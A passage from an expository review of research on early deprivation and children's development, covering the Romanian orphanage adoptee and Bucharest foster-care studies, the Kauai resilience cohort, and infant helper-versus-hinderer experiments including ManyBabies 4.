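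Comparing cultures is therefore more useful for ruling conditions out than for showing that they are necessary. If children who hear little talk as babies grow into decent adults, decency doesn't depend on being talked to at that age. But comparing cultures can't show whether comfort or familiar caregivers are necessary, because no community in these studies raises its babies without them, although some orphanages have.

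## Children from Romanian orphanages, 1990 to 2026

Romania's communist dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, wanted a larger population, and in 1966 his government banned most abortions. Many poor families then had children they couldn't support, and the state took the children in. *Romania to close its last orphanages from the 1990s* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 children were living in the country's institutions in the 1990s.

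*Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) describes orphanages with extremely poor hygiene, too little food, hardly any personal care and very little for the children to see or do. By some estimates, infections killed 40 percent of the children each winter. Staff worked in shifts, and each might look after a dozen or more children. Visitors often remarked on how quiet the wards were, as the babies had mostly stopped crying because nobody came when they did.

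Ceaușescu fell in December 1989, and foreign families soon began adopting children from Romanian orphanages. One long study followed some of those who went to Britain. Another, begun a decade later in Bucharest, randomly assigned children to foster families.

### The adoptees in Britain

The psychiatrist Michael Rutter started the English and Romanian Adoptees study in the early 1990s. His team recruited 165 children who had arrived from Romania between two weeks and 43 months of age. For comparison, they recruited 52 children born in Britain who had been adopted before six months of age and had never suffered deprivation. The team assessed both groups at ages 6, 11 and 15, and again at 22 to 25.

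Most of the Romanian children had entered an institution soon after birth. How long they stayed depended largely on when the regime collapsed, and much less on how well they were developing. This makes cause and effect much clearer than in Bowlby's study of young thieves. Adoptive parents may still have preferred livelier children, but Sonuga-Barke and colleagues found no significant difference in birthweight between children who left early and those who left late. The high death rate would also tend to leave hardier children in the group that stayed longest.

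Children who had spent less than six months in an institution, including 21 who had come straight from their families, did about as well as the British adoptees at most ages and on most measures. Children who had stayed longer than six months did much worse. Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) note in *The adult outcome of childhood quasi-autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* that risk rose sharply at about six months and then increased little with each further month.

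At age six, many of the children who had stayed longer approached strangers as if they knew them and seemed unaware of social boundaries. Many were inattentive and overactive, and many had an IQ below 80. A smaller number had what Rutter called quasi-autism. Like autistic children, they had intense, narrow interests and difficulty with social give-and-take, but they approached other people unusually readily, and a smaller share of them were boys than among autistic children.

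The friendliness, the inattention and the autistic-like features lasted into adulthood, despite 20 years or more in supportive families. Low IQ did not last, and by their twenties the adoptees who had stayed in the orphanages longer than six months were no more likely than the British adoptees to score below 80. Emotional problems were no more common than in the other groups at age six, but three to four times as common by adulthood.

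Among the Romanian adoptees who had spent more than six months in an institution, 36 percent were unemployed as young adults, compared with 14 percent of the British adoptees. Between the ages of 15 and 23, 43 percent had used mental health services, compared with 10 percent of the British adoptees. But about a fifth of this Romanian group had no serious problem at any assessment.

The adoptees with quasi-autism did worst. Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues found that 59 percent of them were unemployed, compared with 26 percent of the other adoptees who had spent more than six months in institutions. 57 percent had ever had a romantic relationship, compared with 86 percent of the others. Both groups had spent about the same time in institutions, 18 or 19 months on average, so something else determined which children were worst affected.

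Most of these children became close to their new parents, and only one of the adoptions in the study broke down. As young adults, 68 percent of those who had stayed in an orphanage longer than six months described a good relationship with their parents, compared with 50 percent of the British adoptees, a difference that could be due to chance. These are the adoptees' own ratings, and about a quarter of the sample had dropped out by then. Still, they suggest that a child who has no steady caregiver in the first year can come to love one later.

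It is unclear whether a critical period closes at six months, because nearly all the children entered an institution at about the same age, so those who left later were both older and had been deprived for longer. Babies usually start to show a strong preference for particular people in the second half of their first year, so the step at six months may mean that they need someone to attach to by then. It could equally mean that a baby can recover from a few months of deprivation at any age, but not from many. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to study children who entered institutions at different ages. Not every effect shows a step. In 2020, Nuria Mackes and her colleagues scanned 67 of the Romanian adoptees as young adults and found that each extra month in an institution went with a slightly smaller brain.

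### The Bucharest trial

The American researchers Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah set up the Bucharest Early Intervention Project in 2000 and 2001. Their team screened 187 young children in six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. They then drew slips of paper from a hat to assign the remaining 136, who were about 22 months old on average. Half went to foster families, and the other half received care as usual, which at first meant staying in the institution. Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time, so the team recruited 56 families itself. Social workers visited the families regularly and encouraged them to commit emotionally to the child.

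The researchers left half the children in institutions even though they expected institutions to be bad for them. In their defence, the places in foster families wouldn't have existed without the study. Romanian officials made all later decisions about where the children lived, and the researchers say that no child stayed in an institution solely because of the trial.

The trial assigned children at random, so its results can't be explained by families choosing the healthier children. The adoptee study could only make that explanation unlikely. The trial also shows what happens to similar children who stay in institutions longer, whereas every child in the adoptee study had left. But no child in the trial joined a foster family until nearly seven months of age, so it can't test whether six months is a turning point. The adoptee study can at least compare children who left before and after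 that age.

King and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project*, combined 7,088 measurements taken between the ages of 30 months and 18 years. The foster care group did better by an average of 0.26 standard deviations across IQ, physical growth and brain activity, and its psychiatric symptoms were lower by 0.25 standard deviations. These average differences are modest, but the size of the difference varied a lot between outcomes.

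| Outcome | Foster care group compared with care as usual, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| IQ | 0.39 higher |
| Height, weight and head size | 0.28 higher |
| Brain activity (share of electrical activity in the alpha band) | 0.06 higher; could be chance |
| Failure to seek or accept comfort | 0.61 lower |
| Indiscriminate friendliness | 0.35 lower |
| Anxiety, depression and similar problems | 0.22 lower |
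| Aggression, rule-breaking and similar problems | 0.15 lower; could be chance |
| Inattention and hyperactivity | 0.05 lower; could be chance |

Foster care had its largest effect on whether a child turned to a caregiver for comfort. Some of that effect may come from foster parents answering questions about their children more favourably than orphanage staff did. But the Strange Situation, which doesn't depend on caregivers' opinions, gave a similar result. In 2010 Anna Smyke and her colleagues reported that 49 percent of the foster care group were securely attached at 42 months, compared with 18 percent of the care-as-usual group and 65 percent of local children who had never lived in an institution.

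Inattention hardly improved, and was also among the problems that lasted in the British adoptees. Setionago (2026), in *Early neglect may disrupt how the brain fine-tunes itself during adolescence*, describes lasting differences in how brain activity matured in teenagers who had spent their earliest years in Romanian orphanages. These differences were associated with poorer attention and self-control, and foster care didn't remove them. Poor self-control matters for conduct because someone can care about another person and still fail to hold back an angry word or a blow.

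For most outcomes, the benefits of foster care were as large in the late teens as in early childhood. *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* reports that at 18, the foster care group's average IQ was nine points higher than that of the care-as-usual group. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a follow-up that Megan Hare and her colleagues published in *Developmental Psychology*. They assessed how well 93 of the original 136 participants, now nearly 19, managed everyday life, including looking after themselves, communicating and getting on with people. The foster care group performed like typical people aged about 15, and the care-as-usual group like those aged 12 and a half. Both groups were well behind the young people who had never lived in an institution.

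Hare's team also found that the quality of care at ages 12 and 16, as rated by project staff who knew the families, statistically accounted for at least part of the difference between the two groups. Teenagers who cope well may be easier to care for, so coping well may also have led to better care.

The trial probably underestimates how much a stable family helps. King and colleagues compared the children by the group they were originally assigned to, wherever they later lived. This keeps the comparison fair, because the children who moved may have differed from those who stayed. But by age 18, all but 13 of the care-as-usual group had gone to live in families, and 37 of the 65 foster children with follow-up data had left their first foster home. The trial therefore mostly compares children who joined a family early with children who joined one later or, in a few cases, never did.

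### Age at placement

Within the foster care group, children who joined families earlier had higher IQs. *Foster care promotes adaptive functioning in early adolescence* reports that at age 12 the researchers judged 79 percent of those placed before 20 months to be functioning adequately, compared with 46 percent of those placed later. The figure was 56 percent for the whole foster care group and 23 percent for the care-as-usual group, whom the researchers had not assigned to families. Even the children placed later were therefore about twice as likely to be functioning adequately as those in the care-as-usual group.

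King and colleagues found that the advantage of early placement had faded by adolescence, both for psychiatric symptoms and for a combined measure of IQ, growth and brain activity. By then, staying with the same family mattered more. Teenagers who were still with their first foster parents had fewer symptoms and did better on the combined measure than those who had moved. These results seem to fit a continuing need for reliable care better than a critical period that ends in infancy. But all the foster children had joined a family by 33 months, so the trial did not test what happens when a child first joins a family at six or ten.

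The researchers also didn't assign age at placement or stability at random, and some placements may have broken down because of the child's own problems. This is less likely because the children who later moved had seemed similar to the others when the trial began, but problems could have appeared afterwards.

### Whether the children cared about others

Most of these results are weak evidence about values, because a person can have a low IQ and poor concentration and still be kind. The best direct evidence comes from a questionnaire, the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits, in which a parent or the young person rates 24 statements from 0 to 3. Some of the statements are about how openly the young person shows feelings. A higher total means stronger callous-unemotional traits.

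Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015), in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, measured these traits when the trial's children were 12. They had scores for 95 of them and for 50 local children who had never lived in an institution. The children from institutions scored higher on average.

Pasalich and colleagues found no significant difference in average scores between children randomised to foster care and those randomised to care as usual. But children in the care-as-usual group were 7.2 times as likely to score above a cut-off for very high traits. Foster care could in principle have prevented extreme callousness while leaving the average almost unchanged. More worryingly, the ratio may reflect chance. The review describes the cut-off as two standard deviations above the sample's average, and few children in any group of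 95 score that high, so a handful could account for the whole difference.

The effect also appeared only in boys, who made up about half of the trial. A benefit found in only one sex in a sample this small needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily, and nobody has done so, because this is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to an institution.

Humphreys and colleagues then examined how foster care had helped the boys. Boys whose caregivers had responded more to their distress at 42 months tended to score lower at 12, and this accounted for at least part of the effect of foster care. The caregivers' warmth did not help explain the effect. The result fits the cross-cultural evidence, in which comforting a crying baby was universal and smiling at one wasn't. It is also the most specific clue in either study about which part of early care matters for concern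 for others. But the boys weren't randomly assigned to more responsive caregivers, so the link may have another explanation. A boy who shows his distress openly gives adults more to respond to, and that openness may also make him look less unemotional at 12.

The adoptees in Britain provide weaker evidence. Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012), in *Adolescent callous-unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, collected scores when the adoptees were about 15. The parents' ratings averaged 26, above the cutoff of 21 that later researchers proposed for elevated traits. The teenagers' own ratings averaged 20, below the corresponding cutoff of 24. The parents may have noticed a coldness that the teenagers didn't see or admit, or they may have mistaken something else for coldness.

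Parents could have mistaken quasi-autism for callousness. A teenager who misses social cues and rarely shows feelings can look uncaring, and parents did tend to rate adoptees with autistic-like features as more callous. Pasalich and colleagues describe an analysis of the adoptees who had spent at least six months in institutions. Parents gave higher callousness scores to those who had developed quasi-autism, indiscriminate friendliness, inattention or low IQ than to those who had developed none of these. The adoptees' ratings of themselves didn't differ in this way. Long deprivation alone therefore didn't reliably lead to high scores.

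Kumsta and colleagues also compared the highest-scoring fifth with everyone else and found no significant difference in time spent in an institution. The difference was close to significant (*p* = 0.08), and a larger sample might have confirmed it. They nevertheless concluded that callous-unemotional traits can result from institutional deprivation, which may well be true but goes further than this comparison supports.

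High scores didn't usually come with serious misconduct either. Of 22 adoptees whose parents rated them in the top fifth, only three qualified for a diagnosis of conduct disorder, a pattern of serious aggression and rule-breaking. Kumsta and colleagues suggest that the adoptive families may have kept the traits from turning into misconduct, or that callousness after deprivation is a different condition from the usual kind. In the Bucharest trial, however, children with higher scores had more symptoms of conduct disorder.

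The review by Pasalich and colleagues covered 22 studies of people who had lived in institutions, foster homes or other care. Callous-unemotional or psychopathic traits were generally elevated, though many children in care show as much empathy as others their age. Time in care had no significant link with the traits in either of the two studies that measured it, one of which was Kumsta's. The studies did not measure the children's traits before they went into care, and many children enter foster care because of abuse or neglect at home, which may explain the traits. Such earlier mistreatment is less likely to explain them in the Romanian children, since most had entered an institution soon after birth.

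The review found only one other trial that tested a way to reduce these traits in young people in care. Teenagers in foster care who took six weeks of compassion training rated themselves no less callous than teenagers still waiting for the course.

Evidence about conduct is also thin. In the Bucharest trial, foster care had almost no effect on aggression and rule-breaking in early childhood, but a clear effect by adolescence. When the adoptees were in their twenties, parents of those who had spent more than six months in an institution reported more dishonesty, fighting and defiance than other parents did, but the adoptees' own reports showed no difference. Behaviour like this can come from poor self-control or unhappiness as well as from indifference to others. Kochanska's cheating tests or the sharing games from the cross-cultural studies would be more informative.

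### Separating food, stimulation and care

A baby who moved from an orphanage to a family got better food, toys, conversation and medical care, as well as a steady caregiver. Random assignment shows that these changes together helped, but not which of them did.

Malnutrition can't explain all the effects of deprivation. In 2008 the adoptee team looked separately at children who had arrived in Britain at a normal weight. Among them, long deprivation still went with smaller heads, lower IQs and more psychological problems, although malnourished children had somewhat worse outcomes on some measures.

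Researchers in St Petersburg came closer to isolating the effect of the caregiver. They worked in Russian orphanages for babies and young children, where food, toys and medical care were already adequate but each child was looked after by dozens of staff. In one orphanage, the team trained the staff to respond to the children, made the groups smaller and gave each group a few regular caregivers. In another it provided only the training, and in a third it changed nothing. The team reported in 2008 that children improved most where they had both the training and the regular caregivers. These children also grew better on the same food. The team tried each approach in only one orphanage and did not assign the approaches at random, so other differences between the orphanages could have contributed. The main outcomes were growth, general development and how the children behaved with their caregivers,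 so the study does not show whether steadier care also made them kinder.

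## Children who do well despite a bad start, 1971 to 2026

About a fifth of the adoptees who had spent more than six months in a Romanian orphanage had no serious problem at any assessment, even though they had gone without most of what a baby normally gets. Perhaps less of childhood is essential than the averages suggest. Psychologists had already spent decades studying other children who did better than expected.

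### The children of Kauai

In 1955 a team of doctors, psychologists and social workers began following all 698 babies born that year on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. Emmy Werner, a developmental psychologist, and Ruth Smith, a clinical psychologist, later ran the study. The first book about it appeared in 1971, and *Risk, resilience, and recovery* (Werner, 1993) summarises the results up to age 32. Because the study included every baby, it avoided the main flaw in Bowlby's study of young thieves, which missed the separated children who turned out fine.

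Werner classed 201 of the children as high-risk. According to Education Week (1990), these children lived in poverty and had at least three other risk factors, such as health problems at birth, parents who had not gone beyond eighth grade, constant conflict at home, or a parent's alcoholism or mental illness. The team counted only risks present by age two, so a child's later behaviour couldn't affect the label.

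Two-thirds of these children had serious learning or behaviour problems by age 10, and had a delinquency record, mental health problems or a teenage pregnancy by 18. The other 72 grew into what Werner calls "competent, confident, and caring young adults". She based this description on interviews, community records and a personality questionnaire. On the questionnaire, the 72 scored as more nurturant and responsible than the high-risk children who had developed problems. These traits are closer to values than IQ is, but nobody tested what the 72 would give up for someone else.

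All 72 had formed a close bond in infancy with at least one caregiver who gave them plenty of attention. Sometimes this was a grandparent, an older sibling or a regular babysitter. Few had been away from their main caregiver for long in their first year. Later, many could also turn to a favourite teacher, a youth leader or a minister. Werner doesn't say how many of the children who did badly had a bond like this, so we can't tell from her summary how much difference it made.

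As babies, the 72 were also active and affectionate or good-natured, and gave their parents less trouble over food and sleep than the others did. They came from smaller families and read better at age 10. At some point, usually in middle childhood or adolescence, they had to do something that other people depended on, such as caring for younger siblings or running the house while a parent was ill. Werner calls this "required helpfulness". It gives a child practice in looking after others, though parents may also give such jobs to the child who is already responsible.

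At 32, all but two of the resilient people Werner traced had done as well in education and work as people from the island's more secure homes, but their success had drawbacks. They kept their distance from parents and siblings whose troubles might still draw them in, and some were also aloof with other people. About half the men and two-fifths of the women had stress-related complaints such as migraines and backaches.

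Many of the children who had done badly recovered later. Of the 103 people in the birth cohort who had juvenile records, three-quarters of the men and 90 percent of the women avoided arrest as adults. Werner credits community colleges, military service, religious communities and stable marriages with many of the recoveries, but people who were already improving may have been more likely to enrol in college or find a stable spouse. Recovery could also look more common than it was, because her team traced only 80 percent of the high-risk youths with serious mental health problems or delinquency, compared with 88 percent of the resilient group, and searched court records only in Hawaii.

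UC Davis reports that stressful events in childhood, adolescence and early adulthood were all linked to how well members of the cohort coped at 40.

### From invulnerable children to ordinary magic

Early accounts made such children sound fundamentally different from others. *Ordinary Magic* (Masten, 2001) cites a 1975 article about "the invulnerables" and a 1976 *Washington Post* headline, "Trouble's a Bubble to Some Kids". Werner and Smith themselves titled a book *Vulnerable, but Invincible*.

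Ann Masten, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, came to think that children who do well despite severe adversity have no special toughness. She and her colleagues had compared three groups of young people: those doing well after severe adversity, those doing well after little adversity, and those struggling after severe adversity. The first two groups were hard to tell apart. Both tended to have good parenting, reasonable intelligence and a positive view of themselves, and the struggling group had much less of all three. The resilient group had apparently managed to keep the same advantages that other competent children have.

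Masten concluded that resilience usually comes from common human systems working normally. These include ties to competent, caring adults, the ability to think and to control oneself, and the motivation to be effective. On this view, adversity does most harm when it damages one of these systems, for example by leaving a baby with nobody to attach to. That fits the Romanian results well, since the orphanages deprived children of a caregiver as well as of comforts. In the second edition of her book, Masten (2025) describes how researchers have since added brain imaging, genetics and models of complex systems.

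### How many children count as resilient

Masten defines resilience as a good outcome in spite of a serious threat to development. Applying this definition requires judging whether the threat was serious and whether the outcome was good, and researchers have judged both in different ways. For a good outcome, some require good grades and friendships, some require an absence of psychiatric symptoms, and some require both. Some apparent resilience may also just be due to less adversity. In a New Zealand study Masten cites, the teenagers classed as resilient had faced less adversity than the others.

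Adding more requirements makes resilience rarer. Suppose a share *p* of children pass each of *k* tests, and passing one has no bearing on passing another. The share who pass them all is

$$S = p^k$$

If 80 percent of children pass each test and the results are independent, 41 percent pass all of four tests and 26 percent pass all of six. In practice, problems tend to cluster in the same children, so the share falls more slowly as tests are added.

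The share of adoptees who did well after more than six months in an orphanage depends heavily on how "doing well" is defined. The figures come from Sonuga-Barke and colleagues, who acknowledge that their cut-offs were partly arbitrary.

| What counts as doing well | Share who did well |
|---|---|
| No problem at any assessment from age 6 to adulthood | 21 percent |
| Not unemployed as a young adult | 64 percent |
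| Free of problems at one assessment or more | 75 percent |
| At most one of four main problems as an adult | 91.5 percent |

The four main problems are autistic-like features, indiscriminate friendliness, inattention and low IQ. They don't include anxiety and depression, which had become much more common in this group by adulthood. None of the definitions in the table covers whether the person is kind. The 15 adoptees in the top row show that someone can escape the usual effects of long deprivation. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that they care about others as much as most people do.

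### What later experience did for deprived children

The adoptees had all left the orphanages by the age of three and a half, so differences in their later experiences might explain why some recovered more than others. Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, examined the help the 165 Romanian adoptees had received by age 11. About a quarter had seen a mental health professional for a significant problem, and 45 percent had received special support at school. The researchers then tracked how the adoptees' problems changed between age 11 and their early twenties.

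Children who had received help improved more in all four main problems, even after adjusting for time spent in an institution. Support at school was associated with gains in IQ and fewer autistic-like features, while therapy was associated with less inattention and less indiscriminate friendliness. Neither was associated with better mental health in adulthood.

This is encouraging, but the children with the worst symptoms were the most likely to get help, and they also had the most room to improve. People assessed at a bad point tend to look better next time, whether or not anyone helps them. There is a hint of this in the data. Before the researchers adjusted for other factors, children with more bad experiences, such as bullying, family misfortune or a distressed mother, also seemed to improve more in autistic-like features and inattention, and those experiences presumably didn't cause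 the improvement. When the researchers divided the children by how many autistic-like features they had at 11, help was associated with a similar improvement in those features in both halves, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

After the researchers' adjustments, bad experiences predicted none of the outcomes, possibly because the score combined bullying with very different troubles. An earlier analysis of the same adoptees found that bullying was part of the path from early problems to adult anxiety and depression. *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* traces another path through unemployment and poor friendships.

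Early deprivation might also leave people more easily hurt by later stress, an idea known as stress sensitization. Rizeq, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) tested this in 170 of the Romanian and British adoptees in *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events*. Stressful events reported at 15 did not predict more emotional problems in early adulthood among those who had been deprived for longer than six months than among everyone else. This was true both of events outside a teenager's control, such as bereavements, and of events that were partly the teenager's own doing.

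The exception was trouble with peers, which predicted later anxiety and depression only in the long-deprived group. This is plausible, since many of these teenagers already found friendships difficult, but it was the only significant result among six such tests (*p* = 0.03). Six tests can produce at least one result below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance up to about a quarter of the time.

An earlier finding from the Bucharest trial appears to be the opposite. In *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, Wade, Zeanah and colleagues (2019) found that stressful events at age 12 predicted more aggression and rule-breaking at 16 among children randomly assigned to care as usual, but not among those assigned to foster families or those who had never lived in an institution. The ranges of uncertainty for the two randomised groups overlap, so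 the difference between them is less certain than these results suggest.

The two studies may well be compatible. Wade and colleagues also found no sensitization for anxiety and depression, and the adoptees in Britain had all joined families, as the protected group in Bucharest had. If a family prevents most of the sensitization, adoptees shouldn't show much of it. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* found that the Bucharest teenagers assigned to foster care were less irritable at 16, and that those not living in a family at that age were more irritable.

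Good care in middle childhood may matter as much as care in infancy, at least for what a teenager expects from other people. Hare, Psouni and colleagues (2025), in *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents*, gave 16-year-olds in the Bucharest trial lists of words and asked them to make up stories, such as one about a child who has done badly in a maths test. The researchers scored how far someone in each story noticed the trouble, helped and gave comfort. These scores come close to measuring Bowlby's internal working model. Teenagers who had lived in institutions scored lower than those who hadn't, and random assignment to foster care made no significant difference. Better care at ages 8 and 12 predicted higher scores, but the quality of care between 30 and 54 months didn't.

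The earliest ratings of care came from 90 minutes of video, and the later ones came from staff who had known the families for years. The later ratings may have predicted more partly because they were better.

### Whether children need scaffolding

These findings could mean that children don't need much support, because a sound child will grow up well almost anywhere. The problem-free adoptees are the best evidence for this. Some of Werner's results also suggest it. How well high-risk children coped as adults depended more directly on their own abilities, confidence and temperament than on their parents' competence or the support they had at home.

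The other reading is that children do need support, but a small amount is enough, even if it comes late and from almost anyone. The grandparents and babysitters of Kauai fit this reading, as do the people there who recovered in their twenties. Experiments support part of it. The Bucharest children assigned to families did better on average, and Masten describes a randomised study in which helping parents after a divorce improved their parenting and apparently their children's behaviour.

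The second reading is closer to the truth, mainly because almost no one in these studies went entirely without support. The problem-free adoptees had almost none for their first months or years, then a great deal for two decades. On Kauai, even the high-risk children usually had support from relatives, neighbours and schools. The children who stayed longest in the Bucharest institutions come closest to testing the first reading, and they did worst.

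Still, about four-fifths of the long-deprived adoptees had at least one significant problem at some age, even though an adoptive family is a large amount of support. The claim that a small amount is enough is therefore too strong. It's also unclear how much of the support was scaffolding in the strict sense, because researchers recorded whether a child had a dependable adult but not how that adult adjusted the help as the child improved.

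Some children died in the orphanages, and researchers could follow only the survivors, so the first reading looks better than it should. If, for illustration, half of those facing a long stay had died, the 21 percent of survivors with no problems would be about 10 percent of the original group.

Genes probably explain some of the differences among the survivors. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that genes and epigenetic changes (chemical marks that affect how active a gene is) contribute to resilience. If so, some children need less support than others, and we can't judge how much most children need from the few who did well with little.

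An inherited advantage can also help a child by attracting support. On Kauai, mothers responded more warmly to active and sociable babies at age one, as did other caregivers by age two. In middle childhood, these children had more adults to rely on. A child who seems to have done well through temperament alone may therefore also have had help from adults whom that temperament attracted, such as a grandmother, a neighbour or a teacher.

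## Helping and moral preference in babies and toddlers, 2006 to 2026

Werner's resilient children were already active, good-natured babies, long before any teacher or youth leader took an interest in them. Some of what makes people care about others might be there just as early. If so, that part can't come from teaching. Turiel found that three-year-olds think hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it, but they could have been taught this, since most have heard "don't hit" many times. So psychologists began testing babies who couldn't yet talk.

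An early start wouldn't prove that a disposition is inborn. A six-month-old has been fed, carried and comforted since birth, and may have learned a lot from that care without anyone intending to teach. But a moral preference at that age could hardly come from rules or discipline. The psychologist Kiley Hamlin argued in *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* for an innate "moral core" that stays essentially intact throughout life and limits how later experience can shape a person's morality. On that view, childhood experience would contribute much less to a person's values.

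### The climber on the hill

The main evidence came from *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007). Babies watched a wooden disc with googly eyes try to climb a hill and slide back. On some trials another shape pushed the climber to the top from below, and on others a different shape pushed it to the bottom from above. Once the babies lost interest, an experimenter held out the two shapes that had pushed the climber to see which one they would reach for.

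Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Babies also preferred the helper to a neutral shape, and a neutral shape to the hinderer, so they seemed to like the helper and dislike the hinderer. In Scientific American, Goldman quotes the researchers' argument that the babies were judging as outsiders, since neither shape had done anything to them.

Twenty-eight babies is a small sample, but a split as lopsided as 26 to 2 would occur by chance less than twice in a million tries. The babies were almost certainly responding to something, though critics doubted that it was kindness.

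In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012), Scarf, Imuta and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced after reaching the top but not after landing at the bottom. Babies may simply have liked the bouncing and reached for the shape they associated with it. When the team made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, babies chose the hinderer.

In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) replied that Scarf's climber, a wooden disc with eyes, hadn't looked as though it wanted to go up. Its eyes didn't stay fixed on the summit, so babies might not have known that one shape was helping it. When the climber's gaze stayed on the summit, babies again preferred the helper, whether or not the climber bounced. This is a good reply, but it also means that the effect depends on where the climber's eyes point.

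Other failures were harder to explain by the stimuli. In a second puppet show, one puppet helped a character open a box and another slammed the lid shut. In the original study, 75 percent of nine-month-olds chose the helper. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) repeated the experiment twice, with different experimenters each time, and found no preference either time.

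### Pooling the results

*Infants' Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents* (Margoni and Surian, 2018) combined 61 results from 26 published and unpublished studies, covering 1,244 children aged 4 to 32 months. On average, 68 percent of the children chose the character who had behaved well. Correcting for studies that had probably gone unpublished lowered the estimate to 64 percent.

The 64 percent of babies who chose the helper may include some with no moral preference, because a baby choosing at random picks the helper half the time. If 28 percent of babies always chose the helper and the other 72 percent chose at random, the total would also be 64 percent.

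The pattern of results gave more cause for concern. In experiments by Hamlin and collaborators, an average of 71 percent of babies chose the good character, compared with 64 percent in other laboratories. Twenty-four of the results came from groups of exactly 16 babies, and in eight of those groups exactly 12 babies chose the good character. Twelve is the smallest number out of 16 that reaches statistical significance on the test these researchers usually used. A true rate of 68 percent would produce four or five such groups on average. The excess would arise without any cheating if some of the groups with 10 or 11 went unpublished.

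The preference also didn't grow with age. Margoni and Surian took this as a sign that social experience in this period doesn't shape it, but they cautioned that researchers had tended to give older and younger children different tasks.

Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, tried to rule out the usual explanation for a failed replication, a difference in procedure. They used the Hamlin laboratory's own animations of the hill scene, sent Hamlin videos of their pilot sessions, and began the experiment only when Hamlin was satisfied with the procedure. Sixteen of the 32 babies chose the helper.

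### ManyBabies 4

By then Hamlin and many of the critics had agreed to test the question together. ManyBabies, a consortium of infant researchers founded in 2015, runs the same experiment in many laboratories at once. Its fourth project repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents, with Hamlin as senior author. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 babies and could include 567, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Of those who saw the climber helped and hindered, 49.34 percent chose the helper.

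Other babies saw the shapes push a lifeless object up or down the hill, and 55.85 percent of them chose the shape that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from 50 percent, and the two did not differ significantly from each other.

The table shows the results of the hill experiment when researchers measured babies' reaching. Schlingloff and colleagues report the repeat in Hamlin's laboratory.

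| Experiment | Age | Chose the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom | 6 months | 12 of 12 |
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom | 10 months | 14 of 16 |
| Repeat in Hamlin's laboratory, with animations | 8 months | 21 of 32 |
| Repeat in Hamlin's laboratory, with animations | 10 months | 15 of 32 |
| Repeat in Hamlin's laboratory, with animations | Over 12 months | 23 of 32 |
| Schlingloff and colleagues | 14 to 16 months | 16 of 32 |
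| Lucca and colleagues | 5.5 to 10.5 months | 49 percent |

The ManyBabies team preregistered the study by publishing their plan before they saw the results. They therefore couldn't stop testing when the results looked good, choose a favorable analysis afterwards, or leave out a laboratory with disappointing results. With 37 laboratories, one experimenter's habits couldn't determine the outcome. The sample was also large enough to make chance a poor explanation. Even if only half of the 567 babies saw the social version, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, which makes a true rate of 64 percent in this experiment very unlikely and rules out anything close to the 2007 rate.

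Every ManyBabies laboratory showed the same film, whereas the babies in 2007 had watched real objects move, so the study's size doesn't rule out a problem with the film. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis prompted partly by the ManyBabies failure, pooled 181 results from 4,036 infants and again found an average of 64 percent. Results differed between live shows and films, but effects were also smaller in larger samples, which is a reason to trust the average less than the largest study in it.

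Age could also explain the ManyBabies result, because the animations worked in Hamlin's laboratory only with babies over a year old, and the ManyBabies infants were younger. But Schlingloff's babies were 15 months old and showed no preference. The age explanation would also remove much of what made the original finding interesting, because a preference that appears only after the first birthday is much weaker evidence that moral preferences come before teaching.

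*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) offers some further reasons. The hill scene seems to produce weaker preferences than one in which a puppet returns or steals a dropped ball. Reaching gives only one yes-or-no result per baby and requires the baby to be at ease with a stranger. Many of the ManyBabies infants were born around the time of the COVID-19 lockdowns and may have been unusually wary of new people.

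Reinecke (2025), in *Are babies moral blank slates?*, reports that Michael Frank, who founded ManyBabies, warned against concluding too quickly that the 2007 result was wrong. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective by members of the consortium, including Hamlin, says it is difficult to tell whether the phenomenon, the method or the pandemic was responsible. It also describes the consortium's first project, in which 67 laboratories confirmed that babies prefer the sing-song speech adults use with them. So a large study can detect a preference in babies even though they are easily distracted, although that project measured where babies directed their attention, which may be easier than getting them to reach.

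### A success in 2026, and its limits

Woo and colleagues then tested the ball scene over video calls with babies at home. A bear dropped its ball, and one rabbit always rolled it back while another always ran off with it. Both rabbits then appeared on screen for 30 seconds while a recorded voice asked, "Who do you like?" Twenty-two of 24 eleven-month-olds looked longer at the helpful rabbit. The average looking time was about 10 seconds for the helpful rabbit and 6.6 seconds for the other rabbit.

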